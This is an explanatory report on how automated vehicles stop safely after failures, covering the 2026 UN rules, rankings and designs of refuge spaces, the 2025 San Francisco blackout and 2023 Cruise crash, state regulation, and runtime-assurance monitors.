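| Stop in an adjacent lane or on the shoulder | Brakes, steering, indicators and usually some engine power | All of that, plus traffic beside and behind, and whether the space is wide enough and empty |
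| Parking lane, or leaving the road | The same, for longer | All of that, plus its position on a map, junctions, pedestrians and a free space |

A straight stop needs the least equipment and is a reasonable last resort for a slow shuttle, but it is a poor one for a car on a motorway. A car that takes a distance d to stop with its wheels straight on a bend of radius R ends up about d²/(2R) to the side of its lane. If d is 163 metres and the road is a gentle motorway bend of 1,000 metres' radius, that is 13 metres, which could put the car through the barrier. Even on a straight road, a car that starts one degree off course drifts nearly 3 metres over the same distance. From 30 km/h, the same car stops within 9 metres and drifts less than half a metre on a bend of 100 metres' radius.

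An in-lane stop keeps the car from drifting out of its lane if the car still has a working steering motor and some way to locate the lane. But it leaves the car in the path of traffic, so manufacturers would rather have the car reach the shoulder.

To change lanes safely, the car must detect vehicles coming up behind it, and how far back it must detect them depends on when it slows down. Suppose it has already slowed to 80 km/h, traffic in the next lane is still doing 130 km/h, and changing lanes takes five seconds. A car in that lane gains 69 metres during the change, so the rear sensors must reach at least that far, and further to leave any margin. The automated car avoids most of this problem if it changes lanes at the speed of the traffic and then brakes, but it can do so only if the failure leaves it enough time and power.

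ISO 23793 covers the vehicle's behaviour from the start of the manoeuvre until it reaches its minimal risk condition. According to BSI, the standard does not cover detecting the failure or deciding to start the manoeuvre. A car could therefore pass the standard's tests for an in-lane stop and still fail to detect on the road that it needs to stop.

### What the 2026 UN rules leave open

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported. The rules come in two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States.

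Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027, although UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation does not bind manufacturers directly. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start bringing some or all of the text into its own rules, or to explain in writing why it cannot.

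The new rules use the term "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises the drafting papers, lists proposals from May 2026 to replace "minimal risk manoeuvre" with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex table of each text. In the global regulation's table, the drafters also confirmed a deceleration threshold of 4 m/s². In ordinary usage, "mitigated" is a weaker word than "minimal", because a risk can be lower than before without being as low as possible.

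According to draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements state when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is. The vehicle is expected to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Examples of acceptable end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot.

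In April 2026, experts recommended leaving this explanation out because the drafting group had not fully explored how the fallback should differ between two classes of system, and they preferred not to speculate. The later draft restored all but one paragraph of it. A guidance document for both regulations went to the World Forum in November.

SAE International, the engineering society that defined the levels of driving automation, pointed out a related gap in what manufacturers have to report once their vehicles are on the road. According to the summary of its paper in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers must report a vehicle's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition, but not cases where it reaches one in an unsafe place, and the regulation does not define an unsafe place. They also do not have to report conflicts that arise during the mitigated risk condition. Yet in another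 paper, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE held that systems of both classes must aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their operational design domain.

On SAE's reading, then, a car that stops in the middle lane of a motorway may have failed to achieve its aim, but its manufacturer doesn't have to report the stop unless something else, such as a crash, triggers a report. This is a serious omission, because regulators could use records of bad stopping places to find out how dangerous each kind of place is. Under these rules, they would mostly learn about stops that ended in collisions.

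The drafters know the work is unfinished. In September 2026, three months after the vote, the open questions in a British paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs still included how to define the mitigated risk condition, how to assess the risk, and what a manufacturer must do after the vehicle has stopped.

There is also disagreement about how long a vehicle should stay where it is after a crash. The draft global regulation required the vehicle to remain stationary "unless directed by a road safety agent". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that this requirement seems to rely on an agent being nearby, when emergency response times vary greatly across the country. The industry has an interest in looser rules, but it is right on this point, because a car waiting for a police officer on an unlit rural road may be in more danger than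 one that moves to the verge.

### Ranking the places

The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith proposed years ago that SAE should rank the conditions that might count as minimal risk. In a post for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, he lists stopping in place, in an active traffic lane, on a narrow shoulder, on a wide shoulder, in a parking lot and in front of a hospital emergency department. The best place depends on why the car is stopping. The emergency department, for example, would suit a car whose passenger has fallen ill.

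Smith also wants to replace SAE's single definition of a minimal risk condition with two. The "attainable" minimal risk condition is the best state the car can reach with whatever still works, including its automated driving system. The "expected" condition is the state it should reach given the road and the rest of the vehicle, with no allowance for failures of the driving system.

He tests the distinction on three cars that each stop in a traffic lane. The first has a broken driveshaft in heavy traffic and cannot get to the shoulder. The second is on a narrow road blocked by a blizzard or a crash. Even a perfect driving system could not do better in these two cases, so the attainable and expected conditions are the same. The third car hits a deer and loses the sensors it needs to check the way to the shoulder. Stopping in the lane may be the best it can do, but the expected condition was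 a stop on the shoulder, so the driving system has failed.

Smith argues that without that distinction, the levels of automation are no longer distinct. At level 3, a person must be ready to take over, while at level 4 the system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. If that condition is whatever state the system can reach, any system that can stop meets the test for level 4. A manufacturer could also lower the standard for its own car by leaving out a backup power supply. Under Smith's definition, the car would be held to the same standard with or without the backup.

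Smith concedes that it is hard to say where the driving system ends and the rest of the vehicle begins. The failure of a brake actuator, for example, lowers the expectation if the actuator counts as part of the vehicle, but is a breach if it counts as part of the driving system. Manufacturers would have an incentive to classify such parts as belonging to the vehicle, so a regulator that adopted the idea would have to define the boundary itself.

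There is also an engineering reason to have several minimal risk conditions. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems* explains that a safety argument limited to the operational design domain holds only if the vehicle has a way to avoid operating outside that domain, which a minimal risk condition provides. Because systems can degrade in many ways, the paper calls for hierarchies of such conditions. If a car's only plan is to stop on the shoulder, losing a rear sensor leaves it with no plan. A car that can only plan to stop in its lane blocks traffic even when a fault would have let it drive to a car park.

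The safest place to stop depends on conditions at the time, so a fixed ranking is not enough. In a stationary traffic jam, for example, stopping in the lane may be safer than squeezing onto a narrow shoulder. *Developing geometric criteria to ensure Minimal Risk Conditions for highly automated vehicles* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a classification from a 2024 BSI report that tries to allow for this. It runs from designated parking areas, which carry the least risk, through lay-bys, hard shoulders, soft shoulders, side roads and bus or cycle lanes to stops that block a traffic lane completely. The car then adjusts the order for the local road geometry, weather, traffic, passengers and cargo. BSI also treats the stopping place and the drive to it as a single "minimal risk event", so that a car does not choose a safe place that it can reach only by a dangerous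 route.

Suppose a car on the hard shoulder can still drive at 30 km/h, and a refuge lies 2 kilometres ahead, four minutes away. If a tow truck needs 40 minutes to reach either place, driving on is worthwhile as long as each minute of driving adds less than ten times the risk that each minute in the refuge avoids. If the truck needs only four minutes, each minute of driving must add less risk than each minute in the refuge avoids. A car with a minor fault should probably drive on if the truck is 40 minutes away, but one that has lost most of its sensors should stay on the shoulder in either case.

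### Building places to stop

A vehicle can only stop in a refuge if one exists. García and colleagues at the Polytechnic University of Valencia compared three places where an automated car could stop on a motorway: the ordinary hard shoulder; an emergency refuge lane, which is a row of parking slots on the far side of the shoulder; and a "safe harbour", which here means a small car park inside a motorway interchange, usually behind a barrier.

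The researchers tested only the refuge lane on the road. The owners of an Audi Q2, a Volkswagen Tiguan and a BMW 3 Series GT drove towards a parked car along a 2.5-metre-wide lane that stood in for the shoulder, then pulled into a 2.7-metre-wide lane and stopped in front of the parked car. Each owner did this ten times at each of three target speeds, 10, 20 and 30 km/h, for 90 stops in all. The researchers measured the gap between the two cars, corrected it for off-centre stops, and added the moving car's length to get the slot length it needed.

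The average was about 10 to 11 metres at 10 km/h and 12.4 to 12.9 metres at 30 km/h. García and colleagues therefore recommend slots at least 13 metres long. Three such slots, with the minimum 8-metre taper at each end, take up 55 metres of roadside, not counting room for a tow truck.

A 13-metre slot is too short for an articulated lorry and leaves cars little margin. At 30 km/h, the BMW needed 12.9 metres on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. If the stops were normally distributed, more than 40% of the BMW's and roughly 30% of each other car's would have overrun the slot. The researchers advise vehicles longer than 4.8 metres to approach a little more slowly, and note that a vehicle with extensive sensor failures may need more space.

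The drivers were also people with good eyesight in undamaged cars, and they braked gently, at no more than 1.9 m/s² on average. The results are a fair guide to how much room a competent driver uses, but they can't show how accurately an automated system would park after losing a camera, which is what the slots are for.

The refuge lane also needs a clear shoulder leading up to it. A car that moves onto the shoulder at 130 km/h and brakes at 4 m/s² covers another 154 metres before it slows to the 30 km/h that the design assumes. Where a bridge pier or a parked lorry interrupts the shoulder, cars that need the refuge cannot reach it.

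For safe harbours, García and colleagues relied on geometry and existing parking guidelines. The main choice is the angle θ between the parking spaces and the lane beside them. A space of width w takes up w/sin θ along the lane, so steeper angles fit more cars. The angle also affects how a car gets out again. Radar in the rear bumper can detect crossing traffic as the car reverses, but an angled car first has to back up blindly by w cos θ. For spaces 2.5 metres wide, the figures are:

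| Parking angle | Length of lane per car | Blind reversing distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 5.0 m | 2.2 m |
| 60° | 2.9 m | 1.25 m |
| 70° | 2.7 m | 0.9 m |
| 90° | 2.5 m | 0 m |

They recommend an angle of 60 to 70 degrees. A right angle would fit slightly more cars and remove the blind distance, but it would make turning into the space harder, and a car that has just had a failure may not steer well.

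García and colleagues rank the safe harbour as safest, then the refuge lane, then the hard shoulder. The safer places are less available, since a shoulder may be continuous while safe harbours fit only at interchanges. The ranking is plausible, but it is based on distance from traffic and on earlier classifications. The study did not measure crash rates at any of the three, so a road authority could not use it to calculate how many refuges are worth building.

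Refuge capacity is hardest to plan for in bad weather. Mechanical failures mostly affect one car at a time, but a snowstorm can take every automated car on a road out of its operational design domain within minutes. García and colleagues expect those cars to move to the shoulder and crawl along it in search of a free slot, and identify merging into that slow queue as the critical problem. A refuge with three slots would fill almost at once, and the cars behind would then have to stop on the shoulder, which is also the way to the next refuge.

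## When a stopped robotaxi becomes the hazard

A power cut, like snow, can stop many automated cars at once. During one in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, driverless taxis, or robotaxis, made more than 1,500 stops of at least two minutes, and some blocked fire crews and an ambulance. Two years earlier, in the same city, a robotaxi stopped after hitting a pedestrian, then dragged her along the road as it pulled over.

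### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, ran about 1,000 cars in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides, Waymo (2026) said 829 of its cars drove in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

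A Waymo car treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. Sometimes it requests confirmation from a remote assistant before going, and waits at the junction for the answer. The assistant advises the car but does not drive it. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

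The city's side of the story comes mainly from SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the fire, police and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds the text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive. Together with Waymo's filing, they give this sequence:

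| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and finds a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall some cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation far exceed their usual number, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
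| 5:43 p.m. | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking the way to a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service and steps up efforts to park its cars or bring them back |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | Reports of stopped cars reach their peak |
| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's co-chief executive tells the mayor that every car has pulled over or is heading back |

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. They also made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes each in the affected area, for a total of at least 53 hours. More than 96% of those stops ended when the car drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the car in the other 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. At most 829 cars made the stops. SFCTA's account of a March 2026 city hearing describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops.

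These figures are compatible, because even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, more than three-quarters of the crossings would have gone ahead without a long stop. Waymo also points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, and that some of the cars its staff fetched had parked out of the way.

But a high success rate at junctions is little help to an ambulance crew stuck behind a car that fails to get through. SFMTA identified 42 separate incidents with a known location between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven cases, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one of the vehicles behind them by 41 minutes. Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. SFMTA believes its count is far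 too low because its staff were too busy to write reports.

The backlog does not explain everything. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours, yet a fire crew met a stopped car at 2:20 p.m., and dispatchers began calling the hotline at around 3 p.m. At the time, outside experts told Axios they suspected failing mobile networks had cut the cars off from remote staff. In its later accounts, Waymo mentions only the backlog. At the March hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so outsiders cannot easily separate the causes.

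Suspending the service did not clear the streets either. Waymo's protocol is to get passengers to their destinations, so it let them finish their trips, The Voice of San Francisco reported from the hearing. The empty cars then had to find somewhere to park or drive back through the same congestion. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars.

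Waymo has since changed its software so that it can mark an area as blacked out. Cars there no longer need to consult a remote assistant at dark traffic signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). The company also now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly rise.

William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, had argued for letting the cars proceed without the extra check. The 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they can, but Waymo has not said how many a remote assistant had confirmed. The change also removes human oversight just when junctions are most chaotic, and it helps only with dark signals. After an earthquake, cars might need advice about rubble, crowds or closed bridges, and the same queue could form again.

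### Why many stopped cars are worse than one

Engineers usually judge a fallback by what happens when one car uses it. For a single car at a dark junction, waiting a minute for advice is a good choice, because other drivers can go around it and a remote assistant is probably free. Both conditions fail when the same event affects hundreds of cars.

The queue for advice can grow very suddenly. Suppose N cars each drive for Z minutes between requests, an assistant needs s minutes to answer, and c assistants are on duty. Once all the assistants are busy, they finish c/s requests per minute, so each car gets an answer only once every Ns/c minutes. The time it spends stopped for each request is then

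W = Ns/c − Z

If this comes out below s, there is no queue and the car waits only for its answer. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco. With N = 829, c = 70 and an invented answering time of one minute, the results are:

| Driving time between requests | Time stopped per request | Cars stopped at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 1 minute | 14 |
| 20 minutes | 1 minute | 39 |
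| 10 minutes | 1.8 minutes | 129 |
| 5 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 479 |

Going from one request an hour to three barely changes the number of stopped cars, but going from one every ten minutes to one every five nearly quadruples it. The real situation was probably worse than in this simple model, because the assistants also served Waymo's other cities, and stopped cars create confusing traffic that leads to more requests.

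At the hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for Waymo to expand its staff. In the worst case in the table, doubling the number of assistants would be just enough to prevent a queue, but 138 cars would still be waiting for an answer at any moment. If each car asked only every 20 minutes, 39 would be waiting, with no extra staff. So Waymo's decision to reduce requests makes sense for dark signals, but extra staff would help with a wider range of emergencies, including ones that nobody has written software for.

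One stopped robotaxi is tolerable when other vehicles can detour around it, but several stopped at once can also block the detours. Suppose an ambulance has two routes to a patient, and a stopped robotaxi blocks each of them 1% of the time. If the stops are unrelated, the ambulance finds both routes blocked once in 10,000 trips. If a shared cause always stops the cars on both routes together, it finds both blocked once in 100 trips.

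An event that stops many robotaxis at once can also overload the people who would clear them. On the day of the blackout, San Francisco's emergency line received about 40% more calls than on an average day, and the fire department's calls rose by 58%. So as more cars stop, each minute that a car stands in the road becomes more dangerous, and help takes longer to arrive. A manufacturer that estimates the risk per minute and the wait for help from tests of a single car will underestimate both.

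A fleet needs its own fallback, such as keeping cars out of an affected area before they get stuck. Waymo did something similar, but not until nearly an hour after the backlog began and more than three and a half hours after the fire crew reached the substation.

### The robotaxi that pulled over with a person underneath

It can be dangerous for a stopped car to get out of the way as soon as it can, though the blackout might suggest that it should. A collision on 2 October 2023 shows why. That evening, a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, and a human-driven Nissan were crossing a junction side by side. The Nissan hit a woman in the crosswalk and threw her into the robotaxi's lane.

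Cruise (2024) released an investigation it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which drew on a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two reports into one timeline. The robotaxi hit the woman at about 30 km/h, and its left front wheel ran over her. It stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with her underneath. One-twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over. It dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, and made its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

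Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the car's software was designed to pull over after some collisions and stay put after others, depending on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The software wrongly classified this collision as a side impact. Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor side impact because it clears the lane, but it was the wrong manoeuvre here because there was a person under the car.

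Her feet and lower legs were visible throughout to a camera on the car's left side, and the software detected them briefly but did not identify or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software failure, so, as with the unrecognised glass in the first section, the system was badly wrong even though every component was working. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and checked before driving on.

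A much simpler mechanism limited the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's motion and made a wheel spin, and the wheel slip triggered a degraded mode that gradually stopped the car. Without that, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The mechanism still worked because it did not depend on the car's incorrect model of the collision.

Remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact. They could see and hear what had happened, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should at least have needed their permission to move, since it had recent data suggesting it had hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her. Waiting another ten seconds would have added little risk on a street with a speed limit of 25 mph (40 km/h). A rule that made cars wait for remote staff caused the trouble during the blackout, but collisions are far rarer than dark signals,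 so waiting for staff after a collision is much less likely to overwhelm them.

Cruise estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur with this software once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or one to ten times per 100 million miles driven. The company recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was.

Cruise handled the aftermath badly too. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day, but its staff did not point it out in those meetings. They relied on a video to show it, and a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

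### What a survey of stopping incidents adds

In *When Stopping Fails*, Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) collected 11 published accounts of automated vehicles that stopped badly or did not respond properly to people. They sorted these by the part of the driving system that seemed to be at fault: perception, planning, control or a combination. For example, they blamed both perception and planning for a delivery robot that blocked a fire engine, but only planning for several cars that parked badly during a storm in Austin.

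They conclude that automated vehicles need to understand people better, and should recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions, use official data on roadworks and estimate how likely an instruction is to be genuine. One gesture-recognition system they describe was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but only in controlled conditions, without smoke or anything blocking the view. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023) supports this conclusion, with officials describing eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot as much faster than the substitutes that robotaxi companies offer.

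Tandon and colleagues also recommend more remote guidance and remote driving. The blackout is a reason to be cautious about that advice, because the cars there were waiting for this kind of help. The survey does list the difficulty of scaling up remote assistance as an open challenge.

Some incidents in the survey by Tandon and colleagues are weaker evidence than they appear. They write that the robotaxi in the pedestrian case caused more harm by stopping suddenly, although their table describes the dragging correctly. According to Cruise's recall report, the robotaxi stopped and then pulled over, dragging the woman. Tandon and colleagues use the case as evidence against stopping, but staying stopped would have been the better response.

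A Waymo car reportedly blocked an ambulance at the March 2026 mass shooting in Austin, and the survey relies on a news report for this. Futurism describes video of the car blocking a street, which supports the claim but does not show whether the delay harmed anyone. Tandon and colleagues write that cars "abruptly stopped in place" during the blackout, but they do not mention the requests for confirmation that kept many of them there.

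The survey cannot show how common these failures are. Five of its 11 entries come from one hearing in the California legislature, and none includes the number of miles driven. Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small, but say they aimed to make it representative. A selection of public reports is unlikely to be representative, because journalists rarely write about a robotaxi that pulls aside for an ambulance.

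Crash statistics have the opposite weakness, because they leave out harm that occurs without a crash. At the March hearing, a Waymo representative said that the company's cars in San Francisco have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers. If that is right, it is a large benefit. But the figure doesn't count a patient whose condition worsens while a stopped car delays the ambulance, so it can't show whether the fallback is safe.

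### How California and Texas responded

In April 2026, California adopted new rules for automated vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists several that bear on stopped cars, some of which take effect in stages:

- Companies must respond to calls from emergency services within 30 seconds.
- Local officials can declare an emergency zone electronically. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars out of it, and no others may enter.
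- Emergency crews must have access to a manual override, so that they can move a car themselves.
- Companies must report cases in which a vehicle becomes immobilised.

The 30-second rule allows far less time than the 53 minutes that one city employee spent on the hotline during the blackout, but a quick answer doesn't ensure that the car is moved quickly. In the case of the delayed ambulance, staff first asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m. and were calling again 27 minutes later to ask when a field team would arrive.

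Emergency zones have a similar limit. The city had already sent two messages asking companies to avoid the area before fire crews found a Waymo car blocking Grant Avenue. The new rules add the threat of a restricted or suspended permit, which gives companies a strong reason to obey, but the rules can't help a car that is stuck in gridlock or waiting for advice from an assistant who is busy with other cars.

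The manual override is therefore the most dependable of these measures, but it leaves firefighters and paramedics to move the cars. City officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that the company already relies too much on emergency crews. SFMTA found at least four incidents in which crews had moved cars during the blackout, while Waymo knew of two. The DMV's announcement mentions no deadline for a company to collect a stopped car.

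San Francisco wants rules that address the whole fleet. In its February filing, SFMTA asked the state to require emergency plans that match the size of each company's fleet, joint exercises to test those plans, and data on where cars stop and for how long. Waymo had told the Public Utilities Commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission's rulemaking needed to address, because the company had already identified improvements. The city has the better case, because those improvements deal mainly with dark signals, and the city had trouble reaching Waymo even before the blackout. On 8 June 2025, dispatchers called the company's hotline five times without an effective response.

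Texas has also acted, after robotaxis blocked emergency crews. EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026) reported in June that the state would require licences, emergency response plans and stronger oversight of fleets. Such plans could cover the failure of many cars at once if regulators check them against an event as large as the San Francisco blackout.

### When cars fail to stop

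If a regulator penalized companies only when their cars stopped dangerously, it would encourage them to make the cars less cautious. Waymo's freeway record in 2026 shows the risk. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. By June 2026, it had identified at least 13 cases in which its cars drove into freeway sections closed for construction, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco (The American Bazaar, 2026). NHTSA said the software may have missed the closure signs or given priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles.

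Waymo had already paused its freeway rides in May. It began restoring them in Phoenix on 29 July, with other cities to follow, according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Then, in November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

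California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" where construction workers and equipment are present. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, which was five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). The company emphasised that the incidents near Burlingame caused no collisions or injuries, but that is weak evidence of safety because the result could have been different if a worker had been standing in the lane.

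The choice between waiting and going ahead comes down to a comparison. Let p be the probability that going ahead is a mistake, H the harm if it is, and D the harm done by waiting. Going ahead is better when

p × H < D

Suppose, for illustration, that H is 1,000 and D is 1. The car should then wait whenever p is above 0.1%. If hundreds of other cars have also stopped and each further wait does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to 1%, so the car should accept more risk before it waits. Near a work zone, people on foot raise H, which lowers the threshold, so the car should wait at smaller risks. Waymo's blackout software follows this logic by changing the cars' behaviour in a marked area.

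The comparison is reliable only if the estimate of p is accurate. A car that misses a closure sign assigns almost no probability to a mistake and drives on. Cruise's software made a similar error when it misread the collision. Better thresholds cannot fix either problem, so both require an independent source of information, such as a feed of official road closures or a person watching the video.

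The freeway ban leaves Waymo's cars on city streets. Before they can return to freeways, the company must show that they can handle construction zones and emergency scenes, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). In the meantime, it plans to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car.

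## Switching to a fallback before it is too late

A safe state is useful only while a system can still reach it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 mph, two feet from a wall. The car has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop in time. Designers have to work out beforehand where that point of no return lies and build a mechanism that acts before the machine reaches it.

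### The recoverable set

The *recoverable set* of a fallback contains all the states from which it can still reach a safe state without an accident. A state includes speed as well as position. With good brakes on a dry road, a car 40 metres from a wall is recoverable at 50 km/h but not at 100.

The recoverable set also depends on the fallback, and is larger for a car that can brake and steer than for one that can only brake. A car that is too close to an obstacle to stop may still be able to swerve around it, so leaving the recoverable set of one fallback does not make a crash inevitable. *Inevitable collision states*, which introduced the term, defines an inevitable collision state as one from which the system eventually hits an obstacle whatever path it follows.

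Engineers calculate such sets for two different tasks, staying safe for ever and reaching a safe end state. *Gaussian Process Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Probabilistic Safe Set Construction* (2026) sets out both. Let g be the margin to the nearest danger, which is negative once an accident has happened, and let l be positive inside the target region. The system can do the task if V is at least zero, where

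- staying safe: V = max over controls of [min over time of g]
- reaching a safe end (reach-avoid): V = max over controls and arrival times s of min{l at time s, lowest g up to s}

The system fails the first task if it is unsafe at any time. The second task covers only the period up to the arrival time s, so a car that reaches the hard shoulder at 100 km/h passes even if it hits the barrier a second later. *Data-Driven Hamiltonian for Direct Construction of Safe Set from Trajectory Data* (2025) avoids this problem by choosing a target in which the system can remain indefinitely. For a car, that could be a set of places where it is stationary. Hobbs and colleagues note that a fixed-wing aircraft can't stand still but can circle.

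The designer has to choose which stopping places are acceptable, because the mathematics does not determine them. If the target includes a live motorway lane, a car that stops there counts as a success.

### The last moment to brake

Suppose a car is heading straight for a stationary obstacle at speed v and can only brake. The brakes take effect τ seconds after the monitor triggers them, and then slow the car at a. By the stopping-distance formula from the first section, the car is recoverable as long as its distance from the obstacle is at least

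vτ + v²/(2a)

If the sensors detect the obstacle at range R, the monitor can wait at most

t = (R − vτ − v²/(2a)) / v

before it triggers the brakes. The highest speed at which the car can stop within its sensor range is

v_max = √(a²τ² + 2aR) − aτ

The braking limit depends on the friction coefficient μ between tyres and road, with a = μ × 9.81 m/s². For a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a delay of 0.5 seconds and a sensor range of 60 metres, the results are:

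| Friction μ | Distance needed | Longest wait after detection | Highest speed for this range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (dry) | 39 m | 1.0 s | 92 km/h |
| 0.6 | 44 m | 0.8 s | 86 km/h |
| 0.5 | 51 m | 0.5 s | 79 km/h |
| 0.4 (wet) | 61 m | Already too late | 71 km/h |

If the monitor assumes a dry road and waits as long as it can, but the road is wet, the car hits the obstacle at 47 km/h. In general, a car that brakes at the supposed last moment hits at

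v × √(1 − μ_true/μ_assumed)

If friction is only 10% lower than assumed, the car hits at 32% of its original speed, or 23 km/h. Brakes remove energy evenly over the stopping distance, so a tenth of the energy remains at impact, which corresponds to nearly a third of the speed. A monitor that waits until the calculated last moment therefore needs a generous margin.

On the wet road, the car would hit the obstacle at about 10 km/h even if the monitor triggered the brakes on first detection. The car should have been driving more slowly before the obstacle became detectable.

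Moving obstacles make the calculation less certain, because it then depends on a forecast of their movements. *Control Synthesis for Multiple Reach-Avoid Tasks via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses a strict definition, under which the system must be able to reach its target whatever the environment does. In dense traffic, where any nearby vehicle could swerve, hardly any state would meet that definition. *Provably Safe Navigation for Mobile Robots with Limited Field-of-Views in Dynamic Environments* gives a weaker guarantee, that the robot will be at rest if a collision happens. This is reasonable for a slow robot among pedestrians, who can walk around it, but much less useful on a motorway.

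### A simple controller behind a capable one

In April 2026, a prototype YFQ-42 combat drone crashed because of a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Engineers would like to use such controllers before they can prove them safe, and for learned controllers that proof may be a long way off. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes complete verification of realistic systems as out of reach and recommends both testing and protection while the system runs.

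Engineers call this protection runtime assurance. One of its main forms, the Simplex architecture, combines a capable but unverified main controller with a monitor, a simple fallback and a switch. In the version that looks ahead by simulation, each cycle goes as follows:

1. The main controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would be in one time step later if it carried out the command.
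3. The monitor simulates the fallback from that predicted state, and checks that the machine would avoid every danger and end in a safe state.
4. If the check succeeds, the switch passes the command on. Otherwise, the fallback takes over at once, from the current state.

The current state is recoverable because it passed the same check one step earlier. So if the machine starts in a recoverable state and the predictions are right, it stays in recoverable states, however bad the main controller's commands are.

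Suppose the car in the example is 41.5 metres from the obstacle on a dry road, and the monitor works in steps of a tenth of a second. If the main controller commands a steady 20 m/s, the car will be 39.5 metres away after the next step and need 39.1 metres to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s², the car will still be about 39.5 metres away but need 39.8 metres to stop. The monitor rejects that command and triggers the brakes while the car can still stop in time.

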